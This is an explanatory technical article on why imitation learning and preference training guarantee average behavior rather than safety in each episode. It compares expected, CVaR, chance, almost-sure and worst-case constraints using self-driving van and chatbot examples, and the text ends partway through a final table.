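# Matching average behavior versus guaranteeing each episode in imitation and preference training

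## Training on demonstrations and ratings, and what can be promised about one episode

Imitation learning and preference training teach a machine a task whose goal nobody can write down exactly. In imitation learning, engineers record a person or a program doing the task and fit a model to the recordings. In preference training, people compare or score the model's outputs, and engineers adjust the model toward the outputs people favor. Engineers use one or both methods to help train self-driving cars, robot arms and chatbots. Each method usually fits the model to an average, which may be of some measured quantity, the probability given to recorded actions, or the score of the outputs. A system can do as well as its demonstrator on such an average and still, in a few runs out of many thousands, do something the demonstrator would never do.

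Suppose a company that wants a delivery van to drive itself hires a professional driver, the *demonstrator*, and records what the driver sees and does on several thousand trips. An *episode* is one complete run of the system, here a trip from depot to customer. The *policy* is the rule that turns camera images into steering and braking. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, define a policy as a function from states to probability distributions over actions, so the same scene can lead to different actions. The *episode cost* is a number for how badly the whole trip went. In this example, each harsh braking adds 1 point and hitting a pedestrian adds 1,000. A *catastrophe* is an episode whose cost exceeds a stated limit, here 10.

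The same terms apply to a chatbot that answers medical questions. An episode is one prompt with its response, or one conversation, and the policy picks each next word given the words so far. The demonstrators wrote the sample answers that the chatbot first trained on. The *raters* later read pairs of its answers and mark the better one. A needlessly evasive answer might have a cost of 1, and advice to take a fatal dose of a painkiller a cost of 1,000.

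The cost is defined over the episode because some failures don't happen at a single moment. *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* (2026) gives the example of a vehicle whose average speed over a period exceeds a limit. No single state is the violation, so the method labels whole and partial trajectories as safe or unsafe.

### Three objectives that are averages

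In *feature matching*, engineers measure features of every trip, such as speed, the gap to the vehicle ahead, or the number of lane changes. They average each feature over the demonstrator's trips and adjust the policy until its own averages are equal. If the driver makes two lane changes on every trip, a van that makes none on half its trips and four on the other half still matches. The most detailed version matches the *occupancy measure*, which records how often, on average, a policy visits each combination of state and action. Two policies with the same occupancy measure have the same mean for every cost that adds up moment by moment, but they can still differ in whether the bad moments are spread over many trips or concentrated in one.

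*Behavior cloning* treats the recordings as a supervised learning problem, in which the policy learns to predict what the demonstrator did in a given scene. Training raises the average logarithm of the probability that the policy assigns to the recorded actions. The chatbot version is supervised fine-tuning, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier et al., 2025) describes as maximum-likelihood prediction of the next token (a word or piece of a word) in high-quality responses. Suppose a policy behaves exactly like the demonstrator in 99.9% of episodes and does something the demonstrator never does in the rest. Its average log-likelihood on the demonstrator's data falls short of a perfect copy's by −ln 0.999, or about 0.001 nats per episode (a nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms). The shortfall is the same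 whether the policy misses a turning or kills a pedestrian in the remaining 0.1% of episodes. This shortfall is a *KL divergence*, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another that depends on the order of the two. The divergence from the demonstrator to the policy is 0.001 nats, but the divergence from the policy to the demonstrator is infinite, because the demonstrator has zero probability of the bad behavior.

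Preference training replaces the recordings with a *reward model*, a network fit to raters' choices that scores responses. Engineers usually assume that the probability of a rater preferring one response over another is a logistic function of the difference between their scores, so a response that scores 2 points higher has an 88% chance of being preferred. They then train the policy to maximize its expected score over prompts and responses, with a penalty proportional to the KL divergence that keeps it close to a *reference policy*, typically the model after supervised fine-tuning. Some methods add a *cost model*, trained on judgments of which of two responses is more harmful. The score to be maximized is still a mean. If one response in a thousand scores 100 points below the usual level, the mean falls by 0.1, and a gain of about 0.1 on all the other responses offsets it.

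### Five promises about the cost of an episode

Suppose now that the human driver brakes harshly exactly once on every trip, so that every episode has a cost of 1. The self-driving van makes a perfect trip 99.9% of the time, with a cost of 0, and hits somebody in the remaining 0.1%, with a cost of 1,000. In 10,000 trips a day, a fleet of these vans would have about ten collisions, while human drivers would brake harshly 10,000 times and hit nobody. Whether the van is acceptable depends on which of five promises its maker has to keep.

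| Promise | Requirement in this example | Human driver | Van |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected constraint | Mean cost over episodes is at most 1 | 1, passes | 1, passes |
| CVaR constraint | Mean cost of the worst 1% of episodes is at most 10 | 1, passes | 100, fails |
| Chance constraint, tolerance 1% | At most 1% of episodes cost more than 10 | 0%, passes | 0.1%, passes |
| Chance constraint, tolerance 0.01% | At most 0.01% of episodes cost more than 10 | 0%, passes | 0.1%, fails |
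| Almost-sure constraint | Cost is at most 10 with probability one | Passes | Fails |
| Worst-case constraint | Cost is at most 10 under every condition in a stated set | Passes if the cost stays at 1 throughout the set | Fails if any condition in the set leads to a collision |

Wachi and colleagues count the expected constraint, a limit on mean cost, among the most popular formulations in safe reinforcement learning, the branch of trial-and-error training that adds safety limits to the reward. It is technically convenient because the mean cost has the same additive form as the mean reward, so an algorithm can optimize a weighted sum of the two. But a two-line proof in *Beyond Average Safety* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2026) shows that the mean can stay within its limit even when some cases have unacceptable costs. In the proof, the cost is just above the unacceptable level in a small share of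 cases and zero in all others. The mean stays within its limit as long as the share times the unacceptable level is smaller than that limit. For the van, with a mean limit of 1 and a catastrophe limit of 10, this holds for any share below 10%. If 9% of trips have a cost of 11 and the rest have a cost of zero, the mean is 0.99.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) came to machine learning from finance. Chan, Fishman and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, define it as the expected value within the worst tail of a distribution, beyond a chosen quantile. They apply it to performance, where low values are bad; for costs, the tail is at the high end. In a typical thousand trips by the van, the worst ten are one collision and nine perfect trips, so the mean over the worst 1% is 100. The result depends heavily on the fraction chosen. The van's CVaR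 is 1,000 over the worst 0.1% of trips and 10 over the worst 10%, which would just pass. Over all trips, CVaR equals the mean.

A chance constraint limits how often catastrophes happen, regardless of their size. The van would get the same result whether the penalty for each collision was 11 points or a million. For many robots, frequency is still the natural thing to limit, for instance the probability of hitting an obstacle at any time during an episode. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) gives this example and points out that a limit on expected cumulative cost is not equivalent to a chance constraint, although with a suitably chosen cost it can be strict enough to imply one. Because a chance constraint limits a rate, it also permits more catastrophes as use grows. Even at a tolerance of 0.01%, the fleet could have a collision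 every day.

An almost-sure constraint removes the tolerance and must hold with probability one. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) compares it with the expected constraint in a very small problem. At each step, an agent either goes left, which brings one unit of reward and one unit of damage, or goes right and stops. Under an almost-sure limit of 5, the optimal policy goes left five times and then right, so every episode ends with damage of exactly 5. Under a limit of 5 on the mean, the optimal policy goes left with probability 5/6 at every step. Its average reward is also 5, but its damage reaches 10 or more in about 16% of episodes and 20 or more in nearly 3%. This policy earns no more on average than the first, but it counts as optimal because the expected constraint does not penalize variation in damage between episodes.

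The worst-case constraint ignores how probable each condition is, so whether the van meets it depends on where the 0.1% comes from. If the van hits people only when low sun shines on a wet road, and one trip in a thousand meets that condition, then a worst-case promise over all weather fails, but one over overcast days holds. A condition counts if it is in the set the promise covers, even if it has never occurred and has probability zero in any sensible forecast. The collisions might instead come from the policy's own randomness, at the same rate on every road. Then the *mean* cost is 1 on the worst road too, and a maker who promises only that the mean is acceptable under all conditions has kept the promise.

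### What a guarantee ranges over

The table shows counts of episodes from one finished policy in one world. Published guarantees are often based on counts of something else, though their wording can be nearly identical.

For a chatbot, the count may be of prompts. Entesari and Fazlyab impose a chance constraint on fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, to keep it from making the model's behavior less safe. They use 5,000 pairs, each a prompt and a safe response. In the main experiments, at most 5% of the pairs may lose more than 0.1 nats of log-likelihood compared with the model before fine-tuning. That limit alone would let up to 250 pairs get worse by any amount. In training, they replace it with a stricter condition that gives larger drops more weight. If this condition holds, the drops on all the pairs that get worse add up to at most 25 nats. The 5% is a share of a fixed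 list of examples, not the probability that a user who sends one of those prompts, perhaps a hundred times, receives a harmful answer.

A claim made "with 95% confidence" commonly refers to repeated training runs. Suppose the van's maker reports with 95% confidence that the mean cost is at most 1. The 95% describes the whole procedure of collecting data, training and testing. If the company repeated that procedure many times, it would release a policy with a mean cost above 1 in no more than one repetition in twenty. The van that hits somebody on one trip in a thousand has a mean cost of exactly 1, so releasing it counts as a success.

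Chittepu and colleagues' method for language models provides this type of guarantee. They divide the data in two, train a candidate model on one part, and use the other to compute an upper confidence bound on the candidate's mean cost. If the bound exceeds the limit, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found" instead of a model. With a permitted failure rate of 10%, none of 30 repeated trainings produced a model that exceeded the limit. The limit applies to the mean over prompts and responses, and the trained cost model still classed roughly 1 to 3% of the responses as unsafe. The proof also assumes that users send the same mix of prompts after release as before, and that the average of the test costs follows a bell curve. The second assumption is less reliable when catastrophes are rare. If the limit on the van's mean cost were 0.5, the van ought to fail, but a safety test of 1,000 trips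 would contain no collision 37% of the time, and the van would then pass. With 4,000 trips, the size of the held-out set in one of the language model experiments, that chance drops to about 2%.

In an appendix to *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) state explicitly that "safe" means an acceptable *expected* cost, not that each trajectory stays within the limit. Their robots learn while operating, and the theorem covers every policy the algorithm selects during that time. Its "high probability" refers to the randomness of the learning process. Chan and colleagues make a similar distinction in their measurements, reporting CVaR across training runs separately from CVaR across repeated episodes of one fixed policy. Both use the same formula, but CVaR across training runs describes the risk to a company that trains a van, while CVaR across episodes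 describes the risk to people on its route.

A guarantee can also cover several possible models of the environment. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes robust safety, which must hold under modeling errors or disturbances, from a chance constraint. Vignola and colleagues take a similar worst-case approach because they do not know exactly how the robot responds to its controls. They draw a finite set of plausible models and require an acceptable mean cost under each one. The guarantee is probabilistic over learning, and within each model it covers the average over episodes rather than every episode.

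Finally, the reward function may be uncertain. Raters never reveal the standard they judge by, and the reward and cost models only estimate it. A limit on a cost model's mean score does not cover responses the model scores wrongly. Some theorems avoid this problem because they hold for a class of reward functions at once. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study an agent that never observes its payoffs and learns only by asking a mentor what to do. The payoffs cannot influence what the agent does, so the guarantee holds for every payoff function under which advice for one situation remains nearly as good in similar situations.

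### Learning with catastrophes

Alignment researchers got the distinction between average performance and single disasters largely from "learning with catastrophes", a problem Paul Christiano posed in May 2016. Christiano, who later helped develop training from human feedback, defined a catastrophe as an event so bad that we are not willing to let it happen even once, such as a self-driving car accelerating to 65 miles per hour in a residential area and hitting a pedestrian.

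In the formal version, an agent acts in a series of episodes, each of which produces a transcript of observations and actions and a reward between 0 and 1. During training, the agent's designers can show a judge any transcript, including an invented one, and learn whether it is catastrophic. There is no time to ask the judge while the agent is acting. If the agent produces even one catastrophic transcript in the real world, the process ends in failure. Two numbers therefore describe an algorithm: the probability of catastrophic failure, and the total reward given that no such failure occurs. More reward cannot offset a higher probability of catastrophe, a trade that the van's mean cost of 1 allowed. The benchmark is the best policy that never makes a catastrophic decision.

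The problem is solvable only if some policy avoids catastrophe whatever the environment does, and Christiano assumed that one exists. If the judge considered only outcomes, this assumption would be false, since a pedestrian can step out from behind a parked truck two meters ahead of any van. Christiano's judge therefore marks a transcript as catastrophic only when the agent made a catastrophically bad decision and its observations were ones that designers have a right to expect it to handle. This makes the promise achievable but limits it to culpable disasters, and somebody still has to decide which disasters those are. With unlimited access to the judge, designers could solve the problem by searching all possible environments for a catastrophic transcript before each real episode, training on any they find, and repeating until none is left. This search takes exponential time, and adversarial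 training, in which a second system searches for failures, is a practical substitute.

Christiano later described the complementary case in *Low-stakes alignment*. A situation is low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much, so only average behavior over long periods matters. Engineers can then let a system make mistakes, collect the data and retrain it. The formal goal is to lose no more than a constant multiple of ρk√T compared with an aligned system, where T is the number of decisions, ρ is the largest possible loss from one decision, and k is the number of decisions between retrainings. The bound is useful only when ρk is small relative to everything at stake. For the van fleet, retrained every night, ρ is 1,000 points and k is 10,000 trips, so ρk is 10 million points, compared with the 10,000 that human drivers would accumulate in a day. Christiano thought the low-stakes half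 of alignment had a clear definition but the catastrophic half still lacked a satisfactory one.

The √T in that bound is typical of learning theory, and it shows why guarantees on averages give so little protection here. An algorithm that makes about √T serious mistakes in T steps makes 1,000 in the first million and 10,000 in the first hundred million. Its average rate falls from 0.1% to 0.01%, so by the usual criterion it is learning well, even though the total number of serious mistakes keeps growing. Plaut and colleagues observe that this criterion implicitly assumes that catastrophes cannot happen. They replace the sum of payoffs with the product of the probabilities of getting through each step without catastrophe, and require the agent's overall chance of survival to approach the mentor's as T grows. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), a sequel,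 also requires the total chance of catastrophe, not just the average, to go to zero.

Reaching that target requires assumptions that ordinary learning does not. *Online Learning 2*, a follow-up to Christiano's problem, gives conditions, admittedly hard to meet, under which an agent can learn to avoid catastrophes. These include a roughly correct prior hypothesis about where the catastrophes lie and a training phase in which failures do no harm. Plaut and colleagues, who rely on the mentor, prove that in general an agent must keep asking for help at a constant rate or face near-certain catastrophe, even when the mentor is perfectly safe. But if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that is learnable in the ordinary sense, the agent can ask less and less often while its extra risk over the whole run goes to zero.

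## Proofs about matching average features and visit frequencies

In apprenticeship learning, a branch of imitation learning, the learner does not know the reward function but assumes it depends on a known list of features. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) introduced the approach, with driving as the main example. A competent driver can't write down exactly how to trade off following distance, lane choice and distance from pedestrians, but can show how by driving. The paper's proof gives the basic reason for matching averages.

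### From equal features to equal return

Let φ(s) be a list of k features of a state s, each between 0 and 1. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of them, w·φ(s), where the weights w are unknown and their absolute values add up to at most 1. The return of an episode is the sum of its rewards, with the reward at step t multiplied by γ^t for a discount factor γ below 1. Write μ(π) for the discounted feature totals of policy π, averaged over episodes. Because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages, the expected return of π is exactly w·μ(π). If training brings μ(π) within a distance ε of the demonstrator's averages μ_E, then

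|w·μ(π) − w·μ_E| ≤ ‖w‖ ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖ ≤ ε.

The first step uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and the second holds because w has length at most 1. The learner never has to find w, because its expected return is within ε of the demonstrator's under every reward function of this form, including the true one.

The proof works because return is linear in the features. Average features do not determine the probability that an episode exceeds a cost limit, because whether it does is not a linear function of the features.

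The size of ε also matters more than it seems to. If we ignore discounting and give a collision 1,000 times the weight of a harsh braking, as in the van example, a collision gets a weight of about 0.999 and a harsh braking about 0.001, because the weights add up to at most 1. A tolerance of ε = 0.01 then equals about 10 cost points per trip, enough for a collision on one trip in a hundred. Reducing that to one in a million requires an ε 10,000 times smaller. Abbeel and Ng's bound on the number of training rounds grows slightly faster than 1/ε², so it rises by a factor of more than 100 million.

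### A policy drawn once per episode

Each training round adds one policy to a list, starting with an arbitrary one. In every later round, the algorithm finds the reward weights under which the demonstrator beats all the listed policies by the largest margin, then adds the best policy for those weights. It stops when the margin is ε or less. At that point, some weighted average of the policies' features lies within ε of the demonstrator's, though no single policy has to resemble the demonstrator. Each policy after the first is optimal for a guessed reward and may take that reward to an extreme. The algorithm reproduces the weighted average with a *mixture*, drawing one policy from the list before each episode, with probability equal to its weight in the average, and following it to the end.

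Suppose that harsh braking is the only feature, that the demonstrator brakes harshly once per trip, and that the arbitrary first policy does so 200 times. The demonstrator does better than this policy if harsh braking is penalized, so the algorithm next adds a policy that never brakes harshly. The algorithm then stops, because the demonstrator's average of 1 lies between 0 and 200. To match that average, the mixture uses the second policy on 199 trips out of 200 and the first policy on the remaining trip. No individual trip has the demonstrator's single harsh brake. On most trips the van never brakes harshly, perhaps not even for a pedestrian, because the feature list doesn't include pedestrians. A longer list would exclude these two policies, but a mixture would still match its features only on average.

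Abbeel and Ng also describe a way to avoid the random draw. Whatever the true weights are, at least one policy on the list has an expected return no more than ε below the demonstrator's. A designer can therefore examine the policies and pick an acceptable one, and never needs to examine more than k + 1 of them. Abbeel and Ng selected policies this way in their driving simulator. The designer can reject a policy for reasons that no feature captures, but only if the problem appears in the episodes the designer watches.

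### An adversary that chooses the reward

Feature matching keeps the learner's return close to the demonstrator's, which also prevents the learner from doing much better. Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, removed this upper limit by recasting the problem as a game. One player chooses a mixture of policies ψ to maximize w·μ(ψ) − w·μ_E, the learner's expected return minus the demonstrator's. An adversary chooses the weights w, which are now nonnegative and add up to 1, to minimize this difference. The value of the game, v*, is the largest difference the first player can guarantee for every choice of weights. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, v* is the same if the adversary chooses first. The first player can then choose the best policy for those weights, which does at least as well as the demonstrator, so v* is never negative.

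Their algorithm plays this game over T rounds. In each round it computes the best policy for the current weights, then shifts weight toward the features on which that policy did worst relative to the demonstrator. The final mixture picks each of the T policies with probability 1/T. With enough rounds and demonstrations, its expected return is very likely to be at least the demonstrator's plus v* − ε. The learner can beat the demonstrator when v* is positive, but the designers must know in advance whether each feature is good or bad.

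A guarantee against the worst weights is not a guarantee about the worst episode, because the adversary commits to the weights before the episode and the payoff is an average over episodes. Suppose that one feature records whether the van arrived on time and another whether it hit nobody. On half its trips, a policy arrives on time but hits someone, and on the other half it arrives late but hits nobody. Every choice of weights gives this policy an average reward of 0.5. If the adversary could choose after each trip, it would put all the weight on the feature that failed, and the reward would be 0 every time. If F is the list of feature totals from one episode, the mean of min_w (w·F) can be far below the minimum over w of the mean of w·F, and Syed and Schapire's theorem covers only the latter.

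### Visit frequencies and GAIL

A short feature list can leave out something that matters. The longest possible list has one feature for every combination of state and action, and its averages are the occupancy measure. *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) studies this case through inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a cost function from demonstrations and then trains a policy on it. The paper proves that if the method may choose any cost function, with no penalty for complexity, the resulting policy has exactly the demonstrator's occupancy measure. The inferred cost of each state-action pair is set so that the policy visits the pair exactly as often as the demonstrator does.

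Exact matching fails in practice because a finite set of recordings covers very little of a large environment. The measured frequency is zero for most pairs, so an exact match would forbid the policy from ever visiting them. Ho and Ermon's practical method, GAIL, instead minimizes

D_JS(ρ_π, ρ_E) − λH(π).

Here ρ_π and ρ_E are the occupancy measures of the policy and the demonstrator, H(π) is the policy's entropy, a measure of its randomness, and λ is the weight on that entropy. D_JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the sum of the KL divergences from each measure to their average. A classifier network learns to tell the policy's state-action pairs from the demonstrator's, and the policy learns to produce pairs that the classifier labels as the demonstrator's. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026), on imitation among several agents, still presents GAIL in this form.

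This relaxed objective penalizes rare failures only slightly. If a policy spends 0.1% of its time in a state that the demonstrator never visits, and divides the rest of its time in the same proportions as the demonstrator, the divergence is about 0.0007, compared with a maximum of 2 ln 2, or about 1.39. The classifier also judges one state-action pair at a time, so even a perfect classifier's output cannot depend on which pairs occurred in the same episode.

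### Two policies with the same occupancy measure

Consider a task of 100 steps in which the state is just the step number, and at each step the policy either acts correctly or makes an error. Policy A errs with probability 1% at each step, independently of the other steps. Policy B makes one random draw at the start of each episode and, with probability 1%, errs at every step; otherwise it never errs. Both policies err with probability 1% at any given step, so they have the same occupancy measure and the same mean for every additive cost.

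| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean errors per episode | 1 | 1 |
| Episodes with at least one error | 63% | 1% |
| Episodes with ten or more errors | about 1 in 13 million | 1 in 100 |
| Mean errors in the worst 1% of episodes (CVaR) | 4.4 | 100 |

The number of errors in A follows a binomial distribution. The probability of exactly ten is C(100,10) × 0.01¹⁰ × 0.99⁹⁰, or about 7 in 100 million, and higher counts add little to it. If it takes ten errors to cause a catastrophe, B is about 130,000 times as dangerous as A, but if one error is enough, A is 63 times as dangerous as B.

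Mixtures in apprenticeship learning involve the same kind of random draw as B. Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008), in *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming*, showed how to turn any mixture into a *stationary* policy, whose action probabilities depend only on the current state. In each state, the new policy takes each action with the mixture's average frequency across visits to that state. Applying this to B yields A. The expected return stays the same under every reward function, but the chance of ten or more errors falls from 1% to almost nothing, and the chance of at least one error rises from 1% to 63%.

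Syed and colleagues also proved that no two different stationary policies have the same occupancy measure, which limits how far the example generalizes. If the demonstrator and the learner are both stationary and their occupancy measures match exactly, they have the same policy and therefore the same tail. After an exact match, their tails can differ only if at least one of them depends on something that the state does not record, such as B's draw. Human demonstrators often depend on such things. For example, a driver who is tired on one day in a hundred may drive badly all that day, and the recordings have no variable for tiredness. In *Imitation Learning as Return Distribution Matching*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) prove that such differences can be large even in very short tasks. In one three-step task with returns between 0 and 3, every policy that depends only on the state and the step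 has a return distribution at least 0.5 away from the demonstrator's in *Wasserstein distance*, the average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other.

Even stationary policies can differ in their worst episodes when their visit frequencies match only approximately. *Risk-Sensitive Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Lacotte, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2018) shows that if two policies' occupancy measures are within a Wasserstein distance δ, their CVaR, the average cost over the worst fraction α of episodes, can in the worst case differ by δ/α or more. For the worst 1% of episodes, a mismatch of 0.05 can mean a difference of 5 or more. The theorem establishes only that such a gap can occur in some environment, but *RAIL* (Santara, Naik and colleagues, 2017) also reports heavier cost tails in GAIL policies than in their demonstrators on several simulated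 control tasks.

The distinction between average visit frequencies and the frequencies within a single run is older than GAIL. *The Number of Trials Matters in Infinite-Horizon General-Utility Markov Decision Processes* (2024) traces it to work by Derman in 1970. *Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that a policy chosen for its average frequencies need not be the best over a finite number of episodes. In endless runs, the difference can vanish if the process is *unichain*, which roughly means that a run cannot get stuck in one of several separate parts of the state space. B fails this condition because, once the draw is part of the state, no run can move between the states in which B always errs and those in which it never errs. The condition is little help for a delivery trip or a conversation, because these end after a limited number of steps.

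### When an average limits the tail

The most direct way to limit catastrophes by matching averages is to include catastrophe as a feature. This feature equals 1 once in any episode whose cost exceeds the limit, and 0 otherwise. Its mean over episodes is the probability of a catastrophe, so a policy that matches the demonstrator's mean to within ε has a catastrophe rate at most ε above the demonstrator's.

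Matching occupancy measures also matches the distribution of outcomes across episodes only if the state records enough about the past. If the state in the 100-step task included the number of errors so far, A and B would no longer have the same occupancy measure, since B reaches a tenth error in 1% of episodes and A almost never does. Lazzati and Metelli prove more generally that a policy based on the state, the step and the reward accumulated so far can reproduce any demonstrator's return distribution exactly. Their method requires the demonstrator's reward function, which apprenticeship learning was designed to do without. For a chatbot, engineers usually define the state as all the text so far. The occupancy measure then includes the frequency of every complete conversation, so an exact match would also reproduce how often very bad conversations occur. But long conversations rarely occur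 twice, so recordings give very poor estimates of those frequencies.

Discounting also makes the mean of the feature understate the probability of late catastrophes. With γ = 0.99, the value in Abbeel and Ng's grid experiments, a collision at step 500 counts less than 1% as much as one at the start.

Someone also has to anticipate the catastrophe and include it in the features. When the true reward is not exactly a weighted sum of the features, the learner's shortfall can grow in proportion to the largest error in any state. Abbeel and Ng call this graceful degradation, which is accurate for small errors spread over many states. But if the features leave out a collision, the largest error is the full penalty for that collision.

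Matching averages also guarantees each episode, with probability one, when a cost cannot be negative and the demonstrator's mean cost is zero. A nonnegative quantity with a mean of zero is zero with probability one, so a policy that matches this mean exactly satisfies an almost-sure constraint. This doesn't apply to the human driver in the van example, because one harsh braking per trip makes the mean 1. Engineers would need a separate cost that counts only things the driver never does, and the policy would have to match its mean of zero exactly.

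If the mean is small but not zero, Markov's inequality still gives a bound. For a nonnegative cost C and a limit L,

P(C ≥ L) ≤ E[C] / L.

The inequality holds because C is at least L in every episode that reaches the limit and at least 0 in all the others, so its mean is at least L times the probability of reaching the limit. For a mean of 1 and a limit of 10, the inequality allows catastrophes in up to 10% of episodes. With the same mean and a limit of 1,000, it allows them in up to 0.1%, which is exactly the van's collision rate. Lowering the bound to one in a million at that limit would take a mean of 0.001, a thousandth of the human driver's.

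Engineers could instead assign a collision a penalty of a billion. A mean penalty of 1 per trip would then imply at most one collision in a billion trips. But they would have to know that the true mean was 1. With one collision in a million trips, the true mean would be at least 1,000, yet a test of 10,000 trips would contain no collision 99% of the time.

If μ is the limit on the mean cost and τ is the unacceptable cost, Markov's inequality shows that the share of catastrophes is at most μ/τ. A limit on the mean alone cannot give a stronger bound, because the construction by Entesari and Fazlyab, with costs just above τ in some cases and zero in the rest, attains every share below μ/τ.

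A real system is unlikely to have exactly this distribution, in which every case without a catastrophe has zero cost. If ordinary harsh braking contributes 0.9 to the van's mean cost, only 0.1 remains for catastrophes, and the share of trips that can have a cost above 10 falls from almost 10% to about 1%. But a constraint on the mean does not prevent training from eliminating harsh braking, which lets collisions contribute more to the mean without exceeding the limit, as happened with the van.

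Markov's inequality fails if costs can be negative. Entesari and Fazlyab state their proposition for a nonnegative cost, but the usual average constraint in fine-tuning language models applies to changes in log-likelihood, which can be negative. Suppose 99 safe responses each gain 0.1 nats and one loses 9.9. The average change is zero, but that one response has become about 20,000 times less likely.

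### Whether demonstrations can establish a rate of zero

Both the catastrophe feature and the zero-mean condition depend on knowing the demonstrator's true catastrophe rate, but recordings can only provide bounds on it. If n independent episodes contain no catastrophe, the 95% upper confidence bound on the rate is about 3/n. After 3,000 clean trips, the bound is 0.1%, which barely rules out a driver as dangerous as the van. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes about 3 million clean trips.

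Abbeel and Ng's driving experiment did have a collision feature. To demonstrate the style they called "nice", in which avoiding collisions had the highest priority, one of them drove in the simulator for two minutes, producing 1,200 samples and no collisions. The learned policy averaged 0.0001 on the collision feature, or about a tenth of a second of contact every 17 minutes, even though collisions carried the heaviest penalty of the six features they reported. If samples were independent, a demonstrator with the same collision rate would have had an 89% chance of driving those two minutes without a collision.

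Their theorem on the number of demonstrations is much more demanding. With 15 features, it needs about 1.9 million recorded episodes to guarantee, with 95% confidence, an expected return within 1% of the largest possible return. This number is sufficient rather than necessary, and in the grid experiments a few demonstrations brought performance close to the demonstrator's. But those experiments measured average return, which a few typical episodes can estimate well.

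Matching the whole distribution of returns can be even harder. Lazzati and Metelli prove this for *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same set of returns. In some tasks with S states and H steps, (S − 1)^(H−1) − 1 demonstrations leave an expected distance of at least 0.18, even when the learner knows the reward and the dynamics. With 11 states and 11 steps, that is almost 10 billion demonstrations. Checking one limit announced in advance takes far fewer demonstrations, because the learner needs only the probability of exceeding that limit.

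Engineers can also skip the estimate and set the target to zero, because no acceptable driver hits pedestrians. This works for catastrophes they can name but not for the whole occupancy measure, where a zero in the recordings may mean that the driver would never make a certain maneuver or only that the driver never happened to use a certain street. With a target of zero, the remaining uncertainty is about the learned policy, and the 3/n rule applies to its test episodes too. A simulator can supply millions of these episodes, but a test without collisions limits the collision rate only for the conditions that the simulator reproduces.

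## Proofs about copying a demonstrator by maximum likelihood

Behavior cloning needs no feature list or simulator. Engineers choose a class of policies, such as every setting of one neural network's weights, and search it for the policy that gives the recorded actions the highest probability. The theorems about this method concern the probabilities of whole episodes, so they can bound the probability of rare failures, which theorems about average features cannot do. But these bounds are useful only with a great deal of data and some strong assumptions.

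### Why the training loss barely changes

Let P be the distribution of the demonstrator's episodes and Q the distribution of the policy's. The probability of an episode is a product of the policy's action probabilities and the environment's transition probabilities. The transition probabilities are the same for every policy, so whichever policy makes the recorded actions most likely also makes the recorded episodes most likely. With enough recordings, the average loss per episode approaches

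E_P[−log Q] = H(P) + KL(P‖Q).

The entropy of the demonstrator's episodes, H(P), does not depend on the imitator's policy, so maximum likelihood minimizes the KL divergence from the demonstrator to the imitator.

If an otherwise perfect copy moves a share d of its probability onto catastrophes, every episode the demonstrator can produce keeps at least 1 − d of its original probability, so

KL(P‖Q) ≤ −log(1 − d).

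The two sides are equal if the demonstrator never causes these catastrophes. If the copy causes one in every thousand episodes, the excess loss is 0.001 nats, as in the van example. For a chatbot whose answers average 500 tokens, that is 0.000002 nats per token. Engineers can't detect this excess from the loss because nobody knows H(P), the loss of a perfect copy.

A small divergence still gives a strong guarantee if engineers can establish it. If the policy has probability q of doing something in an episode that the demonstrator never does, then KL(P‖Q) is at least −log(1 − q), which is at least q. A divergence of a millionth of a nat per episode would therefore limit all such behavior to at most one episode in a million.

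The average error can also be small even when the error in an uncommon situation is large. *Towards Balanced Behavior Cloning* treats a demonstrator's behavior as a mixture of sub-policies and shows that cloning weights each sub-policy by its share of the data, regardless of its importance for safety.

*Towards Balanced Behavior Cloning from Imbalanced Datasets* (2025) considers a worst case in which all the remaining error falls on one rare sub-policy. If braking for pedestrians makes up 1% of the data and the average divergence is 0.01 nats per step, the divergence during braking could be 1 nat per step. In 63% of those steps, the policy could then do something the driver never does.

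### A bound on everything the demonstrator never does

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, measure the difference between P and Q by the squared Hellinger distance,

D²(P, Q) = ∫ (√P − √Q)²,

which is 0 for identical distributions and 2 for distributions with no episode in common. Let Π be the class of policies, |Π| the number of policies in it, and n the number of independent demonstrations. With probability at least 1 − δ over the recordings, the maximum-likelihood policy satisfies

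D²(P, Q) ≤ 2 log(|Π|/δ) / n.

The constant 2 depends on this definition of the distance, which some papers halve. The proof starts from the average of √(Q/P) over the demonstrator's episodes, which is 1 − D²/2 for any wrong policy. Over n independent episodes, the product of these square roots has an average of (1 − D²/2)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−nD²/2). Training can select the wrong policy only if the recordings are at least as likely under it as under the demonstrator, which makes the product at least 1. By Markov's inequality, the probability of this is at most e^(−nD²/2). Over all the policies whose distance exceeds the bound, these probabilities add up to at most δ.

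Now consider the episodes that the demonstrator never produces. There P is zero, so the integrand is just Q, and these episodes contribute their entire probability q to the distance. Hence

q ≤ 2 log(|Π|/δ) / n.

Nobody has to name the catastrophes in advance, as a designer of features must. The bound covers the combined probability of everything the demonstrator never does. With log(|Π|/δ) = 20, it gives these sample sizes:

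| Rate of episodes the demonstrator would never produce | Added loss per episode | Demonstrations sufficient to rule out a higher rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.01 nats | 4,000 |
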